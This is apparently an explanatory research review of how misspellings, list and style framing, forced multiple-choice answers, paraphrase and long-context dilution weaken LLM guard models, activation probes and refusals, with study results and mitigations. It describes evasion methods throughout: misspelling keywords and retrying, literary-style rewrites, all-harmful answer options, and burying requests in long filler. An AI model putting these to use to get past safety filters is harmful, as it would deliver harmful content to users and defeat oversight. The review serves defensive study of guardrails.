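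Both results come from prompts of the same kinds as the training data. David and colleagues also left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, as Fomin had done in his earlier study of shortcuts. On the seven collections that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, the last-token probe detected an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false positive rate, even without added typos. Clustered errors lowered this to 35.4%.

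Adding the neutral text worked almost perfectly as a repair on familiar data, but it raised detection on the unfamiliar collections to only 47.2%, and clustered errors still lowered detection there by 4.5 points. For this probe, new kinds of prompt were a much bigger problem than typing errors. Typing errors did the clearest damage where the probe had been working well. On one collection, they lowered detection from 82.4% to 71.2%.

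### Typos and guard models

Guard models read the text themselves, so a typo can affect more than the position where it occurs. Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 models, including two general-purpose models acting as filters, for the European Commission's research centre in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, and put one typo in each important word.

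The average miss rate across the 15 models varied with the kind of typo. It was about 7% for correctly spelled unsafe prompts, 11% with an extra letter in each keyword, 17% with a letter missing, and between 19% and 20% with a letter replaced or two letters swapped. Extra letters raised the miss rate least, perhaps because they leave all the original letters in order.

The averages hide very different behaviour. These are the results for replaced letters in five of the models:

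| Guard model | Unsafe missed, correct | Unsafe missed, typos | Safe flagged, correct | Safe flagged, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 3% | 62% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The two Granite models, made by IBM, missed almost no unsafe prompts but flagged many safe ones when the spelling was wrong, so they had probably learned to treat misspelling itself as a warning sign. Misspellings made the Llama Guard models, from Meta, miss more unsafe prompts without flagging many more safe ones.

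Larger guard models did not always handle typos better, which suggests that limited ability is not the whole explanation. Typos hurt the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard less than the 1-billion version, but they raised the miss rate by 15 points for ShieldGemma 9B and 16 points for its 2-billion version. With only 100 prompts, differences of a few points may be chance.

Training data can greatly affect how well a guard model catches mistyped requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model for Russian and includes a test on messages typed with the keyboard set to the wrong alphabet. An early version of the model, with 0.6 billion parameters, missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form. Its training data had included a slightly different version of the mistake, in which a few letters turned into other characters. After the developers corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the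 training examples, a model of the same size missed 12.5%.

The two versions also differed in other ways, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement. The improved model also wrongly flagged 13.9% of harmless requests that the developers had altered in various ways, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. Because every version was the same size, the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have avoided the remaining errors.

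*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a simple link between size and robustness. The researchers collected 900 Polish texts, most of them answers written by language models, and made a second version of each with one to twenty errors. These included missing accents, typing slips and the kinds of mistakes software makes when reading scanned pages. They scored each filter with F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones.

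| Filter | Correct text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the PL-Guard data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with the most Polish training data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as Meta released it | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1, given only the names of the categories | 0.812 | 0.559 |

The combined score fell least for HerBERT, a small Polish language model, and most for GPT-4.1, the largest general-purpose model in the table. GPT-4.1 can surely read Polish with a few spelling mistakes, so its score probably fell for another reason. But the combined score doesn't show whether it missed more harmful texts or flagged more harmless ones.

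HerBERT was trained on Polish texts much like those in the test, which probably helped. Extra training data, most of it machine-translated, raised its score on correct text slightly, to 0.935, but lowered its score on text with errors to 0.879. For a narrow task in one language, suitable training can evidently make up for a model's small size. But when Krasnodębska and colleagues translated the test into English, the original Llama Guard outperformed the version of HerBERT trained on the most data.

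### When the misspelled request reaches the model

None of these filter tests shows whether the protected model would have answered. Xie and colleagues measured this directly by sending eight models 440 unsafe requests, spread evenly over 44 topics. Each model received every request in its original form and in 20 altered forms, one of them with misspellings.

Misspelling had little effect on most of the models. The share of requests answered rose from 18% to 30% for Gemma 7B and from 22% to 30% for Llama 3 8B. It rose from 30% to 35% for GPT-4o, which could be chance with this number of requests. The other five models changed by two percentage points or less, with Vicuna 7B answering slightly fewer requests. The average increase was a little over three points. By contrast, some kinds of persuasion raised GPT-4o's rate by 60 points or more.

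The models in that experiment are old, but *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar ranking of effects for a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the same kinds of altered request. The model answered 34.7% of the requests in Tamil and 29.5% of those in Malayalam. Changes of writing style, a group that includes misspelling, had weaker effects, and the model answered 21.8% of the requests in slang.

Heavy misspelling can lead a model to answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse, or to refuse one it would otherwise answer. David and colleagues compared answers to malicious prompts with and without typing errors in 294 cases. The decision changed in 27. The model answered only the misspelled version in 15 of these and refused only the misspelled version in 12. Most of the 15 had an error in every second word. Because the changes were almost evenly split, they give little reason to think that such errors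 reliably weaken refusals, although the individual failures were real. In one, Llama refused a correctly spelled question about breaking into a guarded building, but gave general information about its security when half the words had typos.

Heavy errors also made the answers less dependable. With an error in every second word, only half of Llama's answers to harmless prompts were substantially the same as before, compared with 82% with the cluster of about three errors. Someone who fills a harmful request with typos may therefore get an answer to a slightly different question.

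A misspelled request produces a harmful answer only if the filter misses it and the model answers it, so modest effects on both can combine into a large one. Llama Guard 3 8B, a filter, missed 1% of correctly spelled unsafe prompts and 13% of those with replaced letters. Llama 3 8B answered 22% of correctly spelled requests and 30% of misspelled ones. If the two failures were independent, misspelling would raise the number of harmful answers from about 2 to about 39 per 1,000 requests. These totals are only illustrative, because the rates come from different sets of prompts and real failures are unlikely to be independent. But almost all of the increase comes from the filter, as one would expect if the main weakness is that the filter handles misspelled text less well than the model does.

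### Accidental and deliberate errors

Most misspellings are unintentional. David and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. People make these mistakes because they type on phones, write in a second language or are in a hurry. Some of them also ask harmful questions, and their typos may get those questions past a filter by accident.

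Accidental errors can fall anywhere in a message, but someone trying to defeat a filter can misspell the words that matter and try again if that fails. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13% of the unsafe prompts with one kind of typo at a time, and 20% when a prompt counted as missed if any of five kinds of typo got it through. A test with random errors will therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can do, while counting the best of many attempts will overestimate the effect of ordinary typing.

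Developers have to guard against deliberate misspelling, but they can't treat bad spelling as evidence of bad intent. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 harmless messages contain typos, and a filter flags 1% of correctly spelled messages and 27% of misspelled ones, as Granite Guardian 3.1 8B did when every keyword contained a wrong letter. It would wrongly flag 60 correctly spelled messages and 1,080 misspelled ones. Real messages usually contain fewer typos than one per keyword, so the second number would probably be lower, but false flags would still mostly affect people who type badly.

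Correcting the spelling before a message reaches the filter would help with both kinds of error. Bassani and Sanchez think cleaning up the input could reduce the problem, but Hosseini and colleagues warn that a spell checker may increase false alarms. For instance, it could change an unusual surname or a foreign word into a word that the filter blocks.

Hosseini and colleagues also suggest temporarily blocking users whose messages the filter repeatedly flags, which would make it harder to keep trying new misspellings until one works. But if the filter also flags innocent typos, the rule would lock out people who had only misspelled several harmless questions.

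## Requests for lists and other formats

Someone looking for lunch ideas might type "Create a list of healthy snacks". The first four words set the form of the answer, and the last two give its subject. If the subject is harmful, a guardrail should react to it whatever the form. A tester who reports that "list formatting" weakens a guardrail could mean any of three things:

- The user asks for the answer as a list.
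- The user writes the prompt itself as bullet points or numbered lines.
- The user demands a fixed structure, such as one choice out of four or a form with set fields.

Researchers have studied requests for lists most closely and have also tested multiple-choice questions on fairly recent models. The idea that bullet points in a prompt weaken a guardrail is based largely on reports of successful attacks, which compared bullet points with whole conversations rather than with the same words in a paragraph.

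### Harmful requests with and without a style

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, separated style from core intent in harmful requests from seven public test collections. GPT-4o shortened each request to the phrase that carried the intent, using only words from the original, and the researchers treated everything it removed as style. A second model checked the results, and the researchers read 100 of them. They discarded the 4% of requests that GPT-4o had left unchanged, which left 2,134 pairs of original and shortened requests.

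They sent both versions to 36 models from seven families. With GPT-4o as the judge, 32 of them gave harmful answers more often when the style phrase was present. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that if style made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about two of every 10,000 such experiments. The trend was much the same when two guard models judged the answers instead.

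The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because models from one family share training data and methods and so aren't 36 independent cases. It also doesn't measure how large the effect is. Mistral's models showed the biggest increases, while the changes for Gemma and Llama models were small or negative. Neither model size nor release date correlated significantly with the increase, so the developer's training methods may matter more.

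The style phrases in this experiment included requests for articles, scripts and instructions as well as lists, so the overall result can't show the effect of asking for a list.

### What the shortened requests leave out

Removing the style can also remove the request. "Create a list of healthy snacks" becomes "healthy snacks", which is only a noun phrase. A model given this phrase may ask what the user wants or reply with a general remark, and a judge would count either answer as safe. Other requests turn into odd commands. "How do I repair a bicycle?" would become "Repair a bicycle", which a chatbot cannot do. The missing request may therefore explain part of the difference between the two versions.

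Shortening can also remove content. One of the examples that Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate began as a question about plagiarising academic work without getting caught and using it to advance a career. The shortened version, "Plagiarize academic work", leaves out avoiding detection, which was part of what the user wanted.

The researchers ran a smaller experiment that helps with this problem. They prepared 50 harmful intents by hand, added six styles to each, and sent them to the same 36 models. Compared with the bare intents, the average attack success rate rose by:

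- 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English
- 13.4 for a news story
- 10.2 for a poem
- 5.1 for a legal document
- 3.5 for computer code
- 1.5 for a list

Adding "create a list" turns a bare phrase into a proper request, but the list version did only slightly better than the bare intent. If the lack of a request explained much of the main result, the difference should have been far larger. Unless two larger effects cancelled out, neither asking for a list nor supplying the missing request made much difference here. The hand-prepared intents may have been clearer than GPT-4o's phrases, though, so the missing request could still have mattered in the main experiment.

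Comparing "Create a list of healthy snacks" with "Tell me about healthy snacks" would be a cleaner test, because both are requests but only one asks for a list. Without that comparison, there is little evidence that an ordinary request for a list weakens a model's guardrails much. The evidence is better for unusual literary styles. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tested leading models and reports a substantial gap between plain harmful requests and versions rewritten in humanities styles, even for the strongest providers.

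### Attention and familiar phrases

To find out why some models were more affected than others, Xiao and colleagues measured attention. As a model processes each token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each of the other tokens it has received. The researchers averaged these weights over the style words and over the words that carried the intent, then subtracted the second average from the first. Models with relatively more attention on style words tended to show a bigger increase in harmful answers (rank correlation 0.456).

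The correlation doesn't show that attention caused the failures. Mistral's models were generally high on both measures and Gemma's were low on both, so any other difference in how the companies trained their models could explain it. On MedSafetyBench, a collection of harmful medical requests, average attention was almost equal on the style words and the other words, but 34 of the 36 models still failed more often when the style phrase was present.

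To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether the answers changed, as Deng and colleagues did when they switched off individual attention heads. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), an analysis of harmful requests written as poems, gives another reason for caution. It found that attention patterns reliably showed whether a prompt was poetry or prose, but not whether the model would answer it safely.

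Xiao and colleagues also searched the public data used to teach the OLMo models to follow instructions. They counted how often pairs of neighbouring words from the style phrases, such as "list of", appeared in it. The pairs were more common in the data when the style phrase had led to a harmful answer than when the model had still refused.

Again, this is only a correlation. The two groups contained different requests, and the ones the model refused may have been more obviously harmful. Phrases that are common in instruction data are probably common in pretraining text too, so the overlap can't show which stage of training mattered, if either did.

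### Harmless lists in the training data

Researchers can test for a cause by fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies often do this to adapt a model to a particular job. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless, and *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) investigates which examples have this effect.

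They searched Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, for harmless examples that produced activations in Llama 2 7B similar to those from ten harmful examples. The closest matches all had answers in the form of lists or bullet points. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on different sets of 100 harmless examples and sent it 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate was 0% before fine-tuning. These are the averages afterwards, over five runs:

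| 100 harmless examples used for fine-tuning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.0% |
| The same random selection, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Mathematics questions | 56.3% |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison because the instructions were the same and only the form of the answers changed. This is strong evidence that list-style answers in the training data can weaken this model's refusals.

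He et al. suggest this may happen because the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses, and training on answers that start with "1." may make that opening more likely than an apology. Lists may not be special, since the mathematics questions did at least as much damage.

The harmless examples the method selected also weakened models other than the one used to select them. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on these examples raised its attack success rate to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for a random selection. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

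These experiments changed the training data but not the style of the harmful requests, while Xiao and colleagues changed both. They took 1,000 harmless instructions, reduced each to its core intent, and made versions that asked for a list or a poem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one style at a time, then tested it on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

Fine-tuning on data in any of the styles made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on lists caused the largest overall increase, and some of it carried over to requests in other styles. The increase was greatest when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. Mixing harmless instructions without a style phrase into the training data removed much of that increase.

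This is better evidence than the comparison of full and shortened requests, because the researchers could compare the model's responses to the same harmful request in the same style before and after training. This avoids the problem of the missing request.

Another control tested whether the model had only learned to react to particular opening words. After training on "Create a list to", it also became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The increase was much smaller when the training examples and the harmful requests shared the opening word but did not both ask for a list. The model had therefore become more vulnerable to harmful list requests in general.

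### A repair with 50 examples

Xiao and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. Their method, SafeStyle, adds harmful requests and refusals written in the same style as the rest of the fine-tuning data. They added 50 of these examples to 10,000 harmless instructions and compared the result with adding 50 safety examples that kept their original mix of styles.

The table shows the change in attack success rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points. The harmful test requests had the same style as the training data.

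| Model and style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, lists | +26.9 | +4.4 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, lists | +7.5 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, poems | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

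Matching the style of the safety examples mattered a great deal for poems. For lists, most of the benefit came from having any safety examples at all, and matching their style added less than half a percentage point on Llama.

SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary safety examples was also small on two public collections of instructions in varied styles. Fine-tuning Llama on one of them, Dolly, raised its attack success rate by 41.6 points without safety examples, but lowered it by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 points with SafeStyle. A developer who fine-tunes a model on mixed data would therefore get most of SafeStyle's protection from a few ordinary safety examples.

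SafeStyle can reduce an existing weakness as well as prevent a new one. When harmful requests asked for answers in Shakespearean English, it lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen by 50.5 points compared with the original model, while ordinary safety examples lowered it by 13.7 points.

The researchers checked that the repaired models still answered harmless requests well by measuring how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-4o's. For lists, this rate rose by 7.0 points for Llama with SafeStyle and by 8.6 points without any safety examples, so the repair reduced the improvement only slightly. But the harmless test requests were ordinary, so they could reveal a model that refused all lists but not one that refused harmless lists on sensitive subjects, such as household products to keep away from children.

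### Prompts written as bullet points

Bullet points in the prompt change what the guardrail reads rather than the form of the answer. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) used them to reduce the computation guard models need. A guard model that checks a whole conversation may have to read thousands of tokens. Kim kept only the user's messages and put them in a single list, which cut the average from more than 3,000 tokens to about 175.

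The idea came from an attack in a 2025 study, cited by Kim, in which Ha and colleagues condensed harmful conversations into single structured prompts. These prompts often had higher success rates than the original conversations, by up to 17.5 percentage points. But condensing a conversation changes its length and number of messages as well as its layout, so the bullet points may have contributed little to the result.

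Kim fine-tuned three guard models separately on full conversations and on each of three layouts, then measured the share of harmful conversations they detected.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bullet points | Numbered lines | Laid out as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

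The bulleted and numbered versions contain the same messages, and the gap between 93.8% and 33.6% for Qwen3Guard probably came from the training rather than from the marks at the start of each line. These figures come from separate training runs on only 779 conversations, and the runs with bullet points used different random seeds from the others. When Kim trained Qwen3Guard on all three layouts together, the gap almost disappeared, with the model detecting 31.4% of harmful conversations with bullet points and 30.2% with numbered lines.

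These detection rates also leave out false alarms, which Kim measured only on a smaller test. In that test, Llama Guard detected 98.0% of harmful conversations in every layout and wrongly flagged 1.1% to 2.2% of harmless ones. Testing whether bullet points are a general weakness would require an unaltered guard model and the same requests written both as paragraphs and as bullet points.

### Fixed answers

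A prompt that requires a fixed format can leave a model no obvious place to refuse. An ordering system creates the same problem if it offers a customer with a nut allergy four dishes that all contain nuts, with no option for "none of these". The instruction to follow the format conflicts with the need to refuse, so this is probably a case of competing objectives.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models with 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. They asked each one as an open question and as a multiple-choice question in which every option was harmful. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 31.0% when the model had to choose and explain its choice, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from zero to 72.3%. GPT-5 reached only 1.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 5.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newer models in the test,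 reached 43.3% in the format that worked best against it.

The researchers also used a stricter measure that counted only answers with concrete harmful detail. Averaged across the models, about 5% of the answers to open questions met this standard in both Chinese and English. When the models had to choose an option and explain their choice, 53.4% of the Chinese answers and 51.7% of the English ones met it.

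Models that resisted these questions didn't always resist harder ones. When GPT-5 wrote a new set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese, the attack success rate against GPT-5 itself rose to 82.7%. Those questions may have been less direct or closer to the boundary of what is harmful, so the format alone can't explain the higher rate.

Two controls help separate the effect of the format from that of the options' content. When Chen and colleagues removed the options but still told GPT-4o to answer and explain, the attack success rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. They also kept the harmful question and the multiple-choice format but replaced the options with harmless ones. On the stricter measure, the share of questions that four models answered harmfully fell from 26.7–71.0%, depending on the model and language, to 0.0–2.0%. Much of the effect therefore depended on the harmful material in the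 options. Turning an open request into a multiple-choice one adds this material, so it changes more than the format.

Giving the models an explicit option to refuse helped most of them. On the English questions, it reduced the attack success rate from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals. At first it learned to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. They then trained it on 210 harmful and 210 harmless questions in the same format. The attack success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. With only 60 questions of each kind, zero failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

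Requiring a fixed structure can make a model safer in some respects. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests of food-ordering assistants that had to produce JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Requiring a set structure reduced the share of unsafe orders that Llama 3.1 8B accepted from 13.3% to 8.3%. The mistakes were of the kind where the model accepts a dish that conflicts with a customer's allergy, not where it answers a harmful request, so the result may not apply to refusals. It still suggests that not every required structure is a weakness.

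### Filters and rewording

If the form of a text can affect a model's refusals, it might also affect a filter's verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether rewording an answer without changing its meaning altered the verdicts of six guard models. They used a small language model to reword answers and discard versions whose meaning had changed. Each guard model then gave every version a safety score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between unsafe and safe.

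The researchers counted how many original answers had at least one rewording that changed the verdict. This happened with fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard model was confident were safe, but with 36% to 75% of those it was confident were unsafe, depending on the guard model. Rewording was therefore much more likely to get an unsafe answer past the filter than to get a safe one flagged.

These numbers probably exaggerate the weakness. Each answer had several rewordings, and it counted if the verdict changed on any of them. The check on meaning was also unreliable. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted were close in meaning according to human ratings. A stricter setting raised this to 83%, but the model then missed most of the pairs that were close in meaning.

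In one published example of the problem, Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people to enter and the first does not, so some difference in the scores may be reasonable. The researchers also wrote sets of equivalent sentences, which avoid most of this doubt. Each polite refusal in these sets had an average Llama Guard score above 0.95, but some of them scored close to zero after particular prompts.

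To reduce the variation, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer a similar score. For n versions with scores p₁ to pₙ and a shared target t, the penalty is

(|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Using the average score as the target made the guard models more consistent but also more likely to call everything safe, so the researchers chose a target that was usually closer to the lower scores. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate of changed verdicts, averaged over the three confidence levels, fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

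Training can make a guard model more consistent without making it accurate. After training, the larger ShieldGemma model's rate of changed verdicts fell by almost half, but its accuracy was only 49.1%. The benefit was also uneven when the researchers reworded answers in styles that the training had not included, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six guard models changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts, but three changed more of their confident "safe" ones.

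Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided the problem of uncertain paraphrases by leaving each answer unchanged and adding text before or after it. They tested eight judges, including two guard models. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% by Llama Guard 4, and no more than 0.6% by any other language model. Additions that made a new claim had larger effects on some judges. One reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, the largest effect. Another led Llama Guard 4 to call 12.3% of the harmful answers it had correctly flagged safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which was less than they normally varied when it judged the same answer repeatedly.

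More recent filters for AI agents seem fairly stable when users reword their requests in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. For the general-purpose models, each of six kinds of rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than trivial changes in spacing did. But these guards can often judge the action without relying on the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts without seeing the request at all. The result is therefore weak evidence about filters that have to judge the reworded text itself.

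Sensitivity to wording is most dangerous when the filter and the model behind it are both sensitive in the same way. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), both tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, and natural rewording can cause both to miss the same requests. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then underestimate how often the combined system fails.

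## Long prompts and long conversations

A request to a chatbot may come with a great deal of other text. A user can paste in a report, software can add documents, or the request can follow fifty earlier messages. The answer can be long too. Each kind of length strains a different part of the system:

- A long user message strains the input filter, which has to find a few harmful words among thousands of harmless ones.
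- Long retrieved documents come from software that searches a collection and adds what it finds to the user's question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The filter may then judge the documents along with the question.
- A long conversation mainly strains the model's own refusals, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues.
- A long answer strains the output filter, much as a long message strains the input filter.

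### Windows, short examples and dilution

Some filters read only the beginning of a text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a filter that compares each input with 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples. It compares them using both a language model's activations and a small program that converts text into numbers. The small program ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. In one test, the filter had to check whether an answer agreed with a passage. The question and answer came after the passage, so the program never processed them in inputs of more than 1,000 tokens.

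The window hurt performance much less in a test on harmful content. Given one harmful and one harmless text, each more than 1,000 tokens long, the small program scored the harmful one higher 76% to 81% of the time. The harmful content ran through the whole text, so the first 256 tokens were usually enough to detect it.

The activation-based part of the filter processed the whole text but did worse. By the same measure, where 50% is chance, it scored 74% on short texts and 55% on long ones. All its examples were short, and activations at the end of a long text differ systematically from those at the end of a short one. When Ronchetti gave it long examples for long inputs, its score rose to 72%, so most of the loss came from the mismatch in length. Safety training has a similar gap because most of it uses short, single prompts, as Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model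 Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*.

Dilution occurs when a filter averages scores over tokens. Suppose a prompt contains 20 suspicious tokens that score 0.9 each, every other token scores 0.05, and the filter flags any prompt with an average above 0.3.

- In a 40-token prompt, the average is (20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.05) / 40 = 0.475, and the filter flags it.
- In a 2,000-token prompt, the average is (20 × 0.9 + 1,980 × 0.05) / 2,000 = 0.0585, and the filter lets it through.

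With the same suspicious tokens in every case, the average for a prompt of n tokens is 0.05 + 17/n. It drops below 0.3 once the prompt is longer than 68 tokens, or about fifty words.

### Taking the maximum

A filter that uses the highest score instead of the average gives both prompts 0.9 and catches both. But it also raises more false alarms, because every extra token is another chance for a mistake. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above 0.3 by accident, independently of the others, the filter will wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless 40-token prompts and 18% of harmless 2,000-token prompts. It would flag almost every harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens.

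A compromise is to average the scores over short runs of tokens and take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this method for probes and called it "max of rolling means". With a window of ten tokens, one stray score of 0.9 among harmless tokens produces an average of only 0.135, while ten suspicious tokens in a row produce 0.9. But the method relies on the suspicious tokens being close together. If they were far apart, no window in this example would average above 0.135.

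Windows can still cause false alarms on specialist text, because a harmless discussion of biology shares many terms with a harmful one. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long, so that one suspicious passage would count for less. They report a 35.55% improvement in detection over strong earlier designs at a 1% false positive rate.

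However, the eight windows may not provide separate evidence. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single token appears in up to 16 windows, and one extreme score could raise all eight. He and colleagues partly address this by penalising uneven scores on harmless training examples. Their method helped less on general conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, than on weapons-related ones, which averaged about 3,000. They think the shorter length may be one reason.

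### Million-token prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered dilution on a much larger scale. They wanted to train probes on short prompts and use them on prompts of any length Gemini accepts. They built long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
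|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe, maximum over windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used as a filter | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

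The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, so small differences between those two columns mean little. But the linear probe clearly failed on long prompts, and switching the attention probe to use a maximum replaced its misses with false alarms.

The attention probe's failure is more surprising, because this probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. Even a much higher weight may not be enough in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. If each of 20 suspicious tokens counted a thousand times as much as a harmless one, they would still make up only about 2% of the total weight.

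Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve arrived at designs based on a maximum by itself. Its best design missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the harmless long prompts.

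None of this solved the problem of long conversations. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. The early messages in those attacks looked harmless or ambiguous, so a filter had to connect several messages instead of finding one suspicious passage.

### Guard models and the share of unsafe text

Surrounding harmless text can make guard models miss unsafe content, much as it would if they simply averaged token scores. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short labelled examples in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. On average, the share of unsafe examples the models caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1% as the text got longer.

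| Guard model | Caught at 250 words | At 4,000 words | At 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Some of the worst results have additional causes. At 32,000 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's verdicts were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as errors. ShieldGemma is based on Gemma 2, which Google built for inputs of about 8,000 tokens, so ShieldGemma's last result may reflect that limit.

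To separate length from dilution, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts with no harmless filler, repeating each unsafe example until the text reached the target length. The share caught still fell, but only from 85.4% to 67.5%. That is a drop of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 51 when the texts were also diluted. If the effects of length and dilution add together, dilution caused roughly two-thirds of the 51-point drop.

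An experiment with six of the guard models supports this. When the researchers hid all the filler from the models' attention, the models caught 70.2% of unsafe texts, up from 47.8%. When they instead hid the unsafe example and left an equally short piece of filler visible, the models still flagged 24.0% of the texts. Shortening the text helped only when the unsafe part remained, and some of the apparent detections in long texts were probably false alarms that happened to count as correct.

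The obvious fix is to split a long text into pieces, check each one, and flag the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. On the main test, a version that based the piece size on the text's length raised the average F1 score for unsafe texts from 0.65 to 0.82. It also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4% because, as with taking a maximum over tokens, one wrong score is enough to flag the whole text. With a fixed piece size of 512 words, the guard models wrongly flagged 34.9% of harmless 32,000-word texts, and with 64-word pieces they flagged 75.5%.

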